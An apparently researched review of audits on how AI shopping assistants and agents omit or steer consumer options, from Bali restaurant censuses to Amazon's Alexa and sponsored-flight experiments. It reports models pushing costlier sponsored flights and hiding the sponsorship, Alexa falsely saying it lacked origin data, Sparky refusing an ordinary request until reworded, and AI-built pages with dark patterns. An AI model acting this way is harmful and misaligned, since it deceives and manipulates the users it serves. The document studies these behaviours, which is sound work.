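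It is hard to measure freedom of choice in a way that accounts for how much the options differ. Van Hees considered a rule under which a new option adds more freedom to a set the further it is from the nearest option already there. Suppose four kettles hold 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 litres, and that the 1.0-litre kettle alone offers as much freedom as the 1.6-litre kettle alone. Adding the 1.4-litre kettle to each gives the set with the 1.0-litre kettle more freedom, because the sizes in that set differ by 0.4 litres rather than 0.2. Adding the 1.2-litre kettle to both sets doesn't change their ranking, since it is 0.2 litres from the nearest kettle in each. The rule therefore implies that the three smallest kettles offer more freedom than the three largest, even though the sizes are 0.2 litres apart in both sets.

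But if we add the 1.2-litre kettle first and the 1.4-litre kettle second, the same reasoning shows that the three largest offer more freedom than the three smallest, so the rule contradicts itself. Van Hees found similar contradictions with several other ways of measuring the distance between an option and a set.

An auditor can still report diversity, but these results suggest that no single number will capture it. Counting groups is crude but practical. Suppose the 20 kettles fall into five types and the page displays four kettles. The page covers 20% of the products either way, but it covers only one type if all four are steel and four types if each is different. The auditor should define the types before looking at the AI-generated page, because it is easy to choose a grouping afterward that makes the page look better or worse.

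Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* challenges the common liberal claim that extra options have value in themselves. Someone who doubts that claim can still use the loss measure, because it counts only what the user could gain by choosing an option.

### Inferring missing options from purchases

All of these methods require some record of what users saw. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) showed in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* that purchases and prices can sometimes reveal which options buyers never considered without such a record.

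One method relies on a symmetry in standard models of choice. If buyers consider every product, a $1 rise in the price of kettle A should increase kettle B's share of sales by as much as a $1 rise in the price of B increases A's share. The two effects can differ if buyers overlook some products.

Suppose many shoppers automatically reorder kettle A and compare alternatives only when its price rises. A $1 rise in A's price then has two effects on B. Some shoppers who already knew about B switch to it, and others notice it for the first time. A rise in B's price has no such effect on attention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use the difference to calculate how attention changes:

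change in log μ per $1 = (effect of A's price on B's share − effect of B's price on A's share) / B's share

Here μ is the probability that a shopper considers the alternatives. If B has 10% of sales, and the two effects are 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, the result is (0.5 − 0.2)/10, or 0.03. A $1 rise in A's price therefore makes shoppers about 3% more likely to consider the alternatives. To estimate μ itself as well as how it changes, the researchers assume that every shopper would consider the alternatives if A became expensive enough.

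Researchers tested a related model, in which each product has its own chance of being considered, on 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices from random selections of ten products sold at the university bookstore, for a total of 7,450 choices. The researchers controlled which products appeared on the screen and made products more likely to appear when their prices were higher. They then tried to work out from the choices and prices alone how often each product had appeared.

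This is close to the problem of detecting narrowing, because the products students didn't consider were missing from the screen. A standard model that assumed the students had seen all ten products estimated the effect of price on choices at less than a third of its true size, because expensive products had appeared more often and so sold more. It also made some products that students rarely saw look like products they disliked. The new model estimated the effect of price on a product's chance of appearing at 0.133 and 0.137, fairly close to the true value of 0.15.

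The method can also simulate what people would choose if they considered everything, which is the hardest of the four reference sets to observe. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl applied it to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for older people, where more than 90% of returning customers keep their existing plan. They estimated that moving everyone to a cheaper plan by default would bring negligible benefits on average, but that moving only people who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

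The method detects inattention only when a change in price or another product feature affects what people consider, which is a serious limitation for AI-adapted interfaces. If an assistant always leaves out a rival's kettle whatever its price, the symmetry can still hold, and the omission will not show up in the price responses.

The model tested at Yale also assumes that a product's chance of being considered depends only on its own features. This assumption fails on a page with four places, because a kettle that becomes cheaper can push another off the page. An auditor who finds signs of missing options in sales data would still need records of the page to tell whether the shopper scrolled past a kettle or the assistant never displayed it.

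## How much of the market do AI recommendations leave out?

AI recommendations can leave out most of a large market, even when the operator has nothing to gain from it. These omissions alone don't show that AI narrows people's choices, because search results, map apps and human shoppers also favour a small number of popular options. Several audits have recorded in detail what AI systems recommend, but few have compared those recommendations with what people would otherwise have seen.

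### A census of restaurants in Bali

*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) compares AI recommendations with a census of cafés, restaurants and bars in two tourist areas of Bali, Canggu and Ubud. The census came from Google's database of places, which returns at most 20 results per search. Pitenin divided the map into cells and, whenever a cell returned exactly 20 places, split it into four smaller ones in case the limit had cut off the list. The final census contained 4,776 venues, gathered through 760 searches and including 70 that the searches had missed but AI systems had named.

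For the August 2026 audit, Pitenin put 96 questions to four systems that could search the web: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. The questions came from eight imaginary kinds of customer, such as a couple planning a date or a remote worker who needs a quiet café with good wifi. Pitenin asked each system every question three to ten times over seven days through its developer interface, which produced 2,208 answers.

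Together, the answers recommended only 689 venues. No system recommended the other 4,087, or 85.6% of the census. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% were never recommended. The census omits many food stalls and other small businesses, and Pitenin estimated that including them would raise the overall share of venues never recommended to at least 92.6%. Recommendations were spread fairly widely among the 689 venues, with 1.9% going to the most recommended venue and 28.5% to the top 25.

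These figures depend on how many different questions an audit asks and how much the answers vary. An adviser who always named the same five venues for each kind of customer in each area would name at most 80 venues and leave out more than 98% of the market, even if every customer got excellent advice. If the AI systems had picked venues at random, their 9,791 recommendations would have left out only about 13% of the market.

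Pitenin did not put the same requests to a map app, so we can't tell from the audit whether AI leaves out more than an ordinary ranking would. Suppose a map app showed the same 20 venues to every customer of the same kind in the same area. It would show at most 320 venues, fewer than half as many as the AI systems recommended. But each customer would see 20 venues, compared with an average of about four in an AI answer. AI can therefore give each person fewer choices while sending people as a group to a wider range of places.

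The four systems' recommendations also differed. Only eight venues made the top 20 of all four, so someone who asks a second assistant may recover some of the missing options. Platforms' rankings already differed before AI assistants. Pitenin cites a 2021 study by Li and Hecht, who found that the top ten restaurants in a city on Yelp and on Google Maps barely overlapped.

### What gets a venue recommended

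Venues with a larger online presence were more likely to be recommended. Having a website multiplied a venue's odds by 1.92, after accounting for the other factors, and listing prices multiplied them by 1.54. Venues with more reviews and more mentions elsewhere on the web were also more likely to appear. The average star rating made no detectable difference to whether a venue appeared, but among those that appeared, venues with higher ratings were more likely to come first.

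This pattern fits a process that filters options in stages before they reach the user. A popular new café with few reviews and no website may drop out during retrieval, before the model can compare its rating with those of other cafés. However, these are correlations, and a website may simply be a sign of a larger or better-run business.

Old information can also lead systems to recommend venues that have closed. Pitenin found 93 recommendations of permanently closed venues, each in a place that an open venue could have had, but only one name that a system had probably invented.

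Norly, which funded and conducted the audit, sells AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, so it benefits from the message that most venues are invisible in AI answers. Pitenin published the analysis plan before collecting the main data and reported some results that are less useful for sales. For example, a listing on Foursquare, another database of places, did not improve a venue's chances of being recommended. An early analysis had suggested a strong benefit, but the effect disappeared after Pitenin corrected errors in matching names in AI answers to venues in the census.

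### Do developer tools show what consumers see?

Pitenin's audit used developer access, which may not match what consumers see. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a 12.0% overlap between the sources on ChatGPT's website and those from its developer interface (API). The overlap for Gemini was similarly low, at 14.8%.

Switching from the website to the API changed the sources more than repeating the question did, so random variation explains only part of the difference. Two answers to the same question shared 26.0% of their sources on the ChatGPT website and 29.8% on the Gemini website.

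The APIs and websites cited some kinds of sources at different rates. OpenAI's API cited more manufacturers, such as Asus and Nvidia, while ChatGPT's website cited more technology publications, such as TechRadar. Gemini's API was 44.4 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube. Auditors who used only OpenAI's API might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT's users mostly get information from manufacturers.

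Neither the consumer sites nor the APIs consistently cited fewer websites. Across all questions, ChatGPT cited 470 different websites through its consumer site and 411 through its API, while Gemini cited 376 and 661. If recommendations follow the same pattern as sources, Pitenin's audit could be roughly right about how many venues AI systems leave out but wrong about which venues a ChatGPT user would see.

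The consumer sites also differed in how strongly they promoted one option. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, with phrases such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%. A shopper who accepts ChatGPT's pick gets little benefit from the other products in the answer.

### Do well-known brands have an advantage?

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested whether AI systems favour popular brands. For this November 2026 audit, they asked 80 questions in Italian about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, and collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with and without web search. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

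With web search on, the systems mentioned brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector. Web search did not reduce this advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it.

One reason may be that the model chooses what to search for. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were in its first search query, before it had any results. For the least popular brands, the figure was 7%. In insurance, the figures were only 8% and 1%.

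Popularity mattered somewhat less when the researchers added a short description of a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible. Without the description, a brand ten times as popular as another got 0.98 more mentions per 100 answers. With it, the difference fell to 0.80. Users who explain their needs may therefore see a slightly less predictable list.

The audit is a poor measure of how many brands AI systems leave out entirely, because it included only brands that at least one system had mentioned five or more times. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't compare AI recommendations with ordinary search. Mentions rose much more slowly than Google searches did, so AI systems may well favour popular brands less strongly than people do when they search for brands themselves.

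Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its product. They gave four models (the same three and DeepSeek-V3.2) five product pages to rank, and changed only the names on one page. Across 24 questions, the page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. Rewriting the text to make it clearer or more authoritative moved the page by only about 0.02 places.

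A less popular real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one, but a more popular brand had no significant advantage over a less popular one. A company founded after a model's training is therefore at a disadvantage, since the model treats its name much like an invented one. All five pages stayed in the ranking, so the experiment measured demotion, not omission. If an assistant showed only the top three, some of these small drops would become omissions.

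### The same favourites for different users

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced ChoiceEval, a method for testing whether AI systems keep recommending the same things to different kinds of user. The test contains 207 questions on each of ten topics, written for nine kinds of user, such as people on a tight budget or those who care most about the environment. The researchers collected the answers a year before publication from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced.

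The researchers took the top five recommendations from each answer and identified the option each model listed most often on each topic. On average across topics, that option appeared in 75.9% of GPT-4o's lists, 71.2% of Gemini's and 70.3% of DeepSeek's. Tesla was in about nine in ten lists of electric cars, and Samsung was in at least 91% of lists of smartphones.

These rates show that the models consistently recommend certain brands, but not that they narrow choice. Samsung is one of the largest smartphone makers, so many human advisers would mention it too, and a list of five still has four other places. To show narrowing, an audit would need to compare these rates with how often Samsung appears in ordinary rankings or in advice from people.

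The researchers compared some results with outside data, mainly to test whether the models favoured American options. Of the ten best-selling running shoe brands, four were American, three European and three Asian, but the models' top recommendations were mostly American. The models also recommended mostly American universities, although only four of the top ten in the QS world ranking were American.

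Other comparisons are weaker. Nine of GPT-4o's top ten cities for a weekend trip were in the United States. The researchers compared this list with the cities that attract the most international visitors, but many weekend trips are domestic, so an American user might find GPT-4o's list more useful. The researchers asked their questions from Sweden but in English, which may have led the models to answer as if the user were American. Verizon, an American phone company, appeared in 88% of Gemini's lists of telecommunications services, where a Swedish customer could have been shown a local company instead.

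### What AI agents buy in a mock shop

An AI agent that makes the purchase reduces the list to one product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice with ACES, a mock online shop. The October 2025 version tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent saw two rows of four products, based on real Amazon listings, and had to buy one that would suit "a typical person".

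The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products, even though the researchers shuffled the products' positions. Claude bought one particular Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models bought it in about 25%. If the agents had chosen at random, they would have bought each watch in 12.5% of trials. Some products never sold, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers.

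To find out what drove these choices, the researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. They then estimated a score U for each product, to which every feature adds or subtracts something. The probability that the agent buys product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

For Claude, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplied its odds of being bought by e^1.06, or about 2.9. The badge would raise a 10% chance of purchase to 24.3% for Claude, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced sales for all three.

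Position could matter even more. Claude bought a product 4.5% of the time when it appeared in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when an otherwise identical product appeared in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce such effects. Sales also shifted substantially between products when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

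Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, who also respond to position and badges. The agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for people. An agent that knows nothing about the buyer could reasonably choose the same good watch every time, so concentration is not necessarily a mistake. It becomes a problem if many people with different tastes delegate their shopping without describing what they want.

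The agents also made clear mistakes. In one test, all the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated product in 28.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in about 15%. A buyer who saw only the final purchase could not notice the mistake.

### Do AI answers narrow more than ordinary search?

Four studies compared AI answers directly with ordinary Google results. Aral, Li and Zuo ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025, covering 243 countries by the second year. Their paper, *The Rise of AI Search* (February 2026), reports that AI Overviews contained less varied information than ordinary results and linked less often to little-visited websites.

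They measured variety by converting each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The passages were the sentences or bullet points of an AI Overview and the short extracts under ordinary search results. The variety of a page is the average of

1 − cos(a, b)

over all pairs of passages a and b. Here cos(a, b) is close to 1 when two passages have similar meanings, so a page of similar passages scores low.

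This measure tends to give ordinary results higher scores, because sentences in one answer are more alike than extracts from separate websites. It also doesn't count options, so four similar sentences that each recommend a different kettle could score lower than four extracts about one kettle's price, history, design and repair. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI Overviews show people fewer products.

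The finding about little-visited websites is also uncertain. In the same paper's supplement, 23.3% of the websites in AI Overviews were outside a list of the million most popular, compared with 21.2% in ordinary results. This difference is in the opposite direction from the main result. The main result averages the shares for each search, so the two calculations may weight the same websites differently.

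*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's ordinary results with those of five AI systems for 4,706 queries run in September 2025. All five cited websites outside the top million more often than Google's ordinary results did. The table compares the ordinary results with AI Overviews.

| Measure | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | Study |
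|---|---|---|---|
| Websites outside the top million | 21.2% | 23.3% | Aral and colleagues |
| Websites outside the top million | 11% | 15% | Kirsten and colleagues |
| Topics covered when systems agreed least | 67% | 55% | Kirsten and colleagues |
| Overlap in links after two months | 45% | 18% | Kirsten and colleagues |

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, also found that ordinary Google search favoured popular websites more than AI Overviews or Gemini 2.5 Flash did. They ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. Ordinary results and AI Overviews each contained about nine sources, but their average Jaccard overlap was only 0.18, and 0.08 for short product searches. An AI Overview therefore leaves out most of the ordinary sources and cites others instead.

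*Navigating the Shift* (2026) likewise found little overlap between the websites that AI systems cited and Google's top ten results. But for niche products and brands, the AI systems tended to rely on the same few sources as each other. Using several assistants may therefore help less with niche purchases.

Results drawn from different sources can still contain similar information. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, the AI systems covered 71% to 78% of the topics the researchers identified for each query, compared with 78% for ordinary results. Ordinary results had a clearer advantage on vague or ambiguous queries, where a list of separate pages can cover several possible meanings.

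Disagreement is also easier to see in ordinary search results than in AI answers. Kirsten and colleagues took a set of yes-or-no questions and classified each AI answer and search result as positive, negative or mixed. All ten search results fell into the same category for only 16% of the questions. An AI system usually gave one answer, and 74% of AI answers were clearly positive or negative. A user who reads only that answer may not realize that other sources disagree.

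Users can still scroll past an AI Overview to the ordinary results. But Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis in which people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows summaries more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

These comparisons provide little evidence that AI search relies more heavily on popular websites. But they compare websites and text, not the products or services people can choose. For example, an AI answer can cite ten little-known blogs that all recommend the same well-known kettle.

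## Do AI systems steer users towards the operator's interest, and do they say so?

An AI answer can omit a café in Bali simply because the café has no website, without anyone gaining from the omission. Showing that an AI system favours the company that runs it is harder, because operators rarely publish their instructions to the system. Some researchers have put pairs of similar questions to retailers' own assistants. Others have written operator instructions themselves and recorded how models respond, or have asked models to build shop pages and checked the results for dark patterns, which are designs that lead users to act against their own interests or intentions.

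### Searching for American-made goods on Amazon

*Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026) tested whether Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's assistant, Sparky, could identify where products were made. Both researchers work at Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy. One of its leaders, Lina Khan, chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when it brought its monopoly case against Amazon.

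Baratta, a writer for the magazine The American Prospect, describes a series of requests for fly-fishing reels, taken from the report. PPC Land describes a contrasting request for Chinese goods.

| Request to Alexa for Shopping | Result |
|---|---|
| Reels "Made in the USA" | The assistant replies that it has no access to that information |
| Reels, with no country mentioned | A large selection, but not the American-made reels the shopper wanted |
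| Reels "in USA" | American-made reels |
| Products "Made in China" | A list of products |

The successful request for reels "in USA" is the most informative because it shows that the assistant could retrieve the products. Its claim that it had no access to the information was therefore misleading at best.

The Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute found the same pattern when it repeated the requests, according to PPC Land. *Walmart and Amazon's AI Chatbots Can Spot 'Made in USA' Fraud* (Adams, 2026) reports that the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a partnership of manufacturers and the United Steelworkers union, also repeated the test. The Alliance campaigns for American manufacturers and Khan has fought Amazon in court, so the newspaper's replication is the most useful of the three. Chance is an unlikely explanation because all three groups got the same result.

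Shoppers can see the refusal, but those who believe the information is unavailable have little reason to rephrase the request. Many would probably drop the condition and choose from the general selection, where nothing indicates that American-made reels exist. A tester would have to compare this selection with Amazon's ordinary results for the same words to establish that it narrows the choice.

The requests show that Alexa treated questions about two countries differently. They don't show that it generally recommends Chinese products over comparable American ones.

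### Amazon's explanation

Amazon denied that it intentionally withholds information about where products come from. In its July statement, quoted in News 12's *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle*, the company said that product pages display the country of origin when it is available and that it was working to improve the assistant's answers. Singh (2026) reports in *Amazon, Walmart chatbots attract senator ire over ‘made in USA’ label snags* that by September Amazon said it was directing customers who ask about origin to product pages in order to prioritize accuracy.

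Some of Meyer and Harris's findings support this explanation. They found that false "Made in USA" claims appeared to be common on both retailers' sites, including on products whose titles claimed American origin but whose listings gave another country. An assistant that relied on sellers' titles would repeat those claims to shoppers.

Amazon also has a legal reason to be more careful about saying a product is made in America than about saying it is made in China. The FTC requires products advertised as "Made in the USA" to be "all or virtually all" made there, and since 2021 it has been able to seek civil penalties for false labels. In July 2025 the FTC wrote to Amazon and Walmart about sellers who appeared to be breaking the rules. A company worried about these rules could have blocked questions about American-made goods without thinking about Chinese ones.

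But the accuracy explanation is incomplete. If information about origin is too unreliable to use, it is unclear why Alexa answered requests for Chinese goods or for reels "in USA". A product page is also not much help to someone who is still looking for a product, since they would have to open the page for each reel.

A retailer's assistant can warn shoppers about doubtful labels instead of refusing to assess them, while leaving the products on the list. Walmart's assistant, Sparky, at first declined the Journal's request to assess the "Made in USA" claims of products in a shopping cart. After the Journal reworded the request, Sparky ranked the same products from "high confidence" to "low confidence/likely not U.S. made".

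### Why the chatbots' own explanations are weak evidence

Meyer and Harris also asked the assistants about the companies' reasons. When they asked why Amazon has no filter for American-made goods, Alexa replied that a filter would "redirect significant sales away from their largest seller base", meaning overseas manufacturers. In a longer version of the reply quoted by EcommerceBytes, Alexa said that 40% to 50% of Amazon's active sellers are in China.

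Inside Retail's *Amazon, Walmart AI detect ‘made in USA’ fraud* reports that Amazon's Alexa, when asked about false "made in USA" labels, replied that "it remains easier to do nothing" until the harm to American brands costs Amazon something. Walmart's Sparky said that the FTC usually pursues manufacturers rather than retailers, and called Walmart's failure to flag suspicious labels "a business calculation, not a legal justification".

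A language model can write a convincing account of a company's motives, like these apparent confessions, without any inside knowledge. It produces a plausible answer from its training text and anything it has looked up. Articles about Amazon's reliance on Chinese sellers are easy to find, and a question about why a company isn't doing more invites an answer about money. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either assistant had access to records of how its owner made these decisions.

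Alexa's remark about sales also concerned the lack of a filter on Amazon's website, not the assistant's refusal to list American-made reels. Amazon could have left out the filter for commercial reasons and blocked the chatbot's answers for legal ones.

Sparky may have been guessing when it explained its refusal to the Journal. It wrote "If I've said in a past conversation that I can't do that", which suggests that it had no record of the earlier conversation, and added that such a refusal would have been "overly cautious". Meyer and Harris had asked a different question, so this explanation does not contradict the one Sparky gave them about business. But it would be arbitrary to treat the business explanation as an admission and ignore the one about caution.

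A chatbot's account of its instructions would be better evidence if it repeated the same instruction word for word in many separate conversations. Auditors could then test whether the chatbot's behaviour matched that instruction, although internal documents would be even better evidence.

### Requests for an investigation

On 26 August, the Alliance for American Manufacturing asked the FTC to investigate AI shopping tools on online marketplaces. Its *Request for Investigation of Online Marketplace AI Shopping Tools* (2026) lists seven questions for the agency. One is whether an assistant is accurate when it says it lacks information about a product's origin, even though that information appears elsewhere on the platform. Outsiders can partly test this by opening the product pages. Another is whether the assistants are more likely to recommend foreign products than comparable American ones,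 which is much harder to test because someone has to decide which products are comparable.

Senators Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, made a similar request in September. They wrote that the assistants could "obscure and suppress" information about American-made goods, according to TechSpot's *Senators urge FTC to investigate whether Amazon and Walmart chatbots obscure* (2026). Their letter quoted Alexa's remark about the seller base, so it relied partly on the weakest evidence in the report.

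The FTC declined to comment on the report in July and on the senators' letter in September. There had been no public sign of an investigation by early December 2026.

### When the operator prefers the more expensive option

Anyone testing Alexa has to guess Amazon's instructions from its behavior. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, published in April 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the operator's instructions themselves. They simulated a flight-booking service that earns extra commission from certain airlines. In the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, they suggested that the model prioritize those airlines but let it decide how far to do so.

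In the first test, a customer asked for a flight on a particular route and date without knowing what was available. The model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so a model's preference for certain airlines could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

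Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows the average rates for five of the models.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The system prompt encouraged sponsored flights, so these figures measure how readily models comply with an operator's wish. A single suggestion that the customer cannot see can be enough to make many models recommend a worse deal. The figures are not evidence that models favour companies without being asked, or that any real booking site uses such a prompt.

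The exact wording of the suggestion mattered little. Two rephrased versions produced no statistically significant change in how often the models recommended sponsored flights.

The researchers then told the models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models changed their recommendations in line with the instructions, though many still recommended some sponsored flights when told to serve only the customer. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. Claude 4.5 Opus, without its extended reasoning mode, recommended it much less often whichever side it was told to serve. An operator that adds "put the customer first" to its instructions therefore needs to test whether the model follows them.

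### Different advice for richer customers

The customers' messages contained details, such as their occupation, that let a model infer their wealth. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Only eight of the 23 models recommended it to poorer customers more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost alike, and three weaker models slightly favoured the richer group.

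Letting models reason before they answered widened the gap. It raised the rate for richer customers by 17.5 percentage points. The rate for poorer customers fell by 9.0 points, but this average drop could be due to chance.

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and for the commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20%. They then estimated what drove each model's choices with this formula:

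P = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ)

P is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The ordinary flight costs cₙ, the sponsored flight costs cₛ, the customer's wealth is w, and the commission rate is r. α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β measures how strongly it responds to the customer's extra cost, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the company's commission.

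Suppose the flights cost $300 and $600. The extra $300 is 30% of the wealth of a customer with $1,000, but only 0.3% of the wealth of one with $100,000. A model with a positive β will therefore recommend the expensive flight less often to the poorer customer.

Most models had a moderate or high baseline rate of recommending the sponsored flight, and they responded more consistently to the customer's extra cost than to the size of the commission. This looks more like following a suggestion than maximizing the company's profit, since a profit-maximizing model should recommend the flight more often for a 20% commission than for 1%. However, some models already recommended it so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate.

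Treating customers differently makes some sense, because an extra $300 matters less to someone with more money. But the richer customer still pays almost double for no stated benefit, and a person's occupation doesn't reliably show what they can afford. Even when a customer had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, models recommended the sponsored one in 21.4% of trials.

Because of these differences, an auditor who tests with only one imaginary customer, such as a surgeon or a cleaner, could seriously misjudge how often an assistant favours its operator.

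### Models disclose prices more often than sponsorship

In a second test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that had no deal with the company. The model also had information about a sponsored alternative. Every model mentioned the alternative at least some of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in nearly every trial, and GPT-5.1 did so in about 88%.

Mentioning another flight adds an option rather than narrowing the choice. The problem is that, on average, the models omitted the price in 21% of these replies and the sponsorship in 65%.

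Mostly older or weaker models hid prices. GPT-3.5 left out the price in 92% of these replies, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus almost always gave it. But Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention sponsorship in at least 95% of such replies in every condition, and GPT-5.1 failed to mention it in 81% to 99%. Claude had been less likely than most models to follow the suggestion to recommend expensive flights, so an assistant that often avoids recommending expensive options may still not disclose the company's interest.

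Wu and colleagues call these omissions concealment. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check whether each reply contained the information. This check can show that information is missing, but not that the model intended to hide it. Whether manipulation requires intent is a separate question.

The researchers found no false statements about features such as cost, duration or stopovers, so a customer who checked the facts in a reply would have found nothing wrong. But some models described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had asked for. Grok 4.1 Fast did this in at least 93% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, even though that flight usually cost more, while Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever did.

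These results concern steering more than narrowing. In the first test, the researchers recorded which flight the model recommended, but not whether the reply also mentioned the cheaper one. If the reply named only the sponsored flight, the customer lost an option without knowing it, whereas listing both and praising the sponsored one was framing. Counting the flights named in each reply would distinguish narrowing from framing.

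### When the instruction should not apply

The last tests used a more cautious system prompt, which asked models to promote certain services only when necessary for the user's benefit. In one, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans.

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while the other nine models did so in at least 60%. Simple obedience explains this result less well, because a model that followed the prompt carefully would first have checked whether an expensive loan was necessary. These nine models may have treated the user's desperation for cash as making a loan necessary, or they may have given more weight to the request to promote the lenders than to its condition.

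In the other test, students asked for help with mathematics problems that the models could solve themselves, and the sponsors were study services. All the models attempted to solve the problems, but Claude 4.5 Opus also mentioned a sponsor in 25% of its replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%. GPT-5.1 never did. Claude was the most careful model about loans but not about study services, so a good result in one setting is not enough to show that an assistant will behave well in another.

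### A request that removes the effect

*Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026) repeated these experiments with twelve models. Its estimate of GPT-3.5's baseline tendency was within four percentage points of the original. It also describes three setup mistakes that produced no visible error and that the original paper's description did not rule out. Other teams could easily get different results from what looks like the same experiment.

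The main new finding is that users could remove the sponsorship's effect on recommendations in all twelve models by adding a request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, to their message. This presumably works because a table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the cheaper flight hard to overlook. Harmful products were the exception, and the researchers concluded that teaching users to ask better questions is not a solution for them.

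A user has to suspect a problem before asking for a table, and the table can show the cheaper flight only if the model's input includes it. In these experiments, the input always included both flights. If a booking site removed the cheaper one before sending the list to the model, the table would omit it too.

Newer models may behave differently from those in either study, and it is hard to predict whether they will treat users better or worse. Wu and colleagues found that larger Claude and Gemini models treated users much better than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models were less favourable to users, particularly to those who seemed wealthy. An operator that upgrades its assistant therefore cannot assume that an earlier test still applies.

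### Hidden choices in AI-written shop pages

A model that writes a whole page can also hide options through the layout. For example, it might leave out the button for declining an extended warranty or put the cheapest delivery option behind a small grey link.

Krauß and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build part of an imaginary online shop with ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 at the time. Participants had it create a product page or checkout, then asked it to change the design to meet a business goal, such as making a sale more likely. They did not ask for anything deceptive, but all 20 pages contained at least one dark pattern, and the average was five.

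We can infer little about narrowing from that result alone, because many dark patterns pressure shoppers without hiding any products. A false "only two left" message beside a kettle may rush the buyer, but every other kettle is still on the page.

*Deception at Scale* (2025) extended this work to more than a thousand shop components from several models. More than half of the components in its first study contained a dark pattern. The most common kind interfered with how the page presented information or choices, such as by hiding essential information or using colour to draw people towards a particular button. Only the hiding is close to narrowing users' choices, and the hidden item may be a fact, such as a delivery charge in tiny print, rather than an option, such as a "no thanks" button.

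In both studies, a developer could have corrected the page before customers saw it. When an AI system builds a page for a single request, no developer has that chance, so any tendency to hide the "no thanks" button would affect the user directly.

### A rule, an instruction or training data?

An assistant can favour its operator because of a fixed rule in the software around the model, an instruction in the system prompt, or a tendency the model acquired in training. The fix depends on the cause. A programmer can delete a rule in minutes, but changing a trained tendency may require retraining the model.

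Alexa's refusal could have any of these causes. The table shows what a tester would expect to see under each one after changing the wording of the request or removing Amazon's instructions. The table is simplified, since a rule may cover several phrases and a trained tendency may depend on the wording.

| Possible cause | Request for "American-made" reels | "Made in USA" request to the same model without Amazon's rules or instructions |
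|---|---|---|
| A rule that blocks the phrase "Made in USA" | Answered | Answered |
| An instruction to avoid questions about American origin | Refused | Answered |
| A tendency from training | Refused | Refused |

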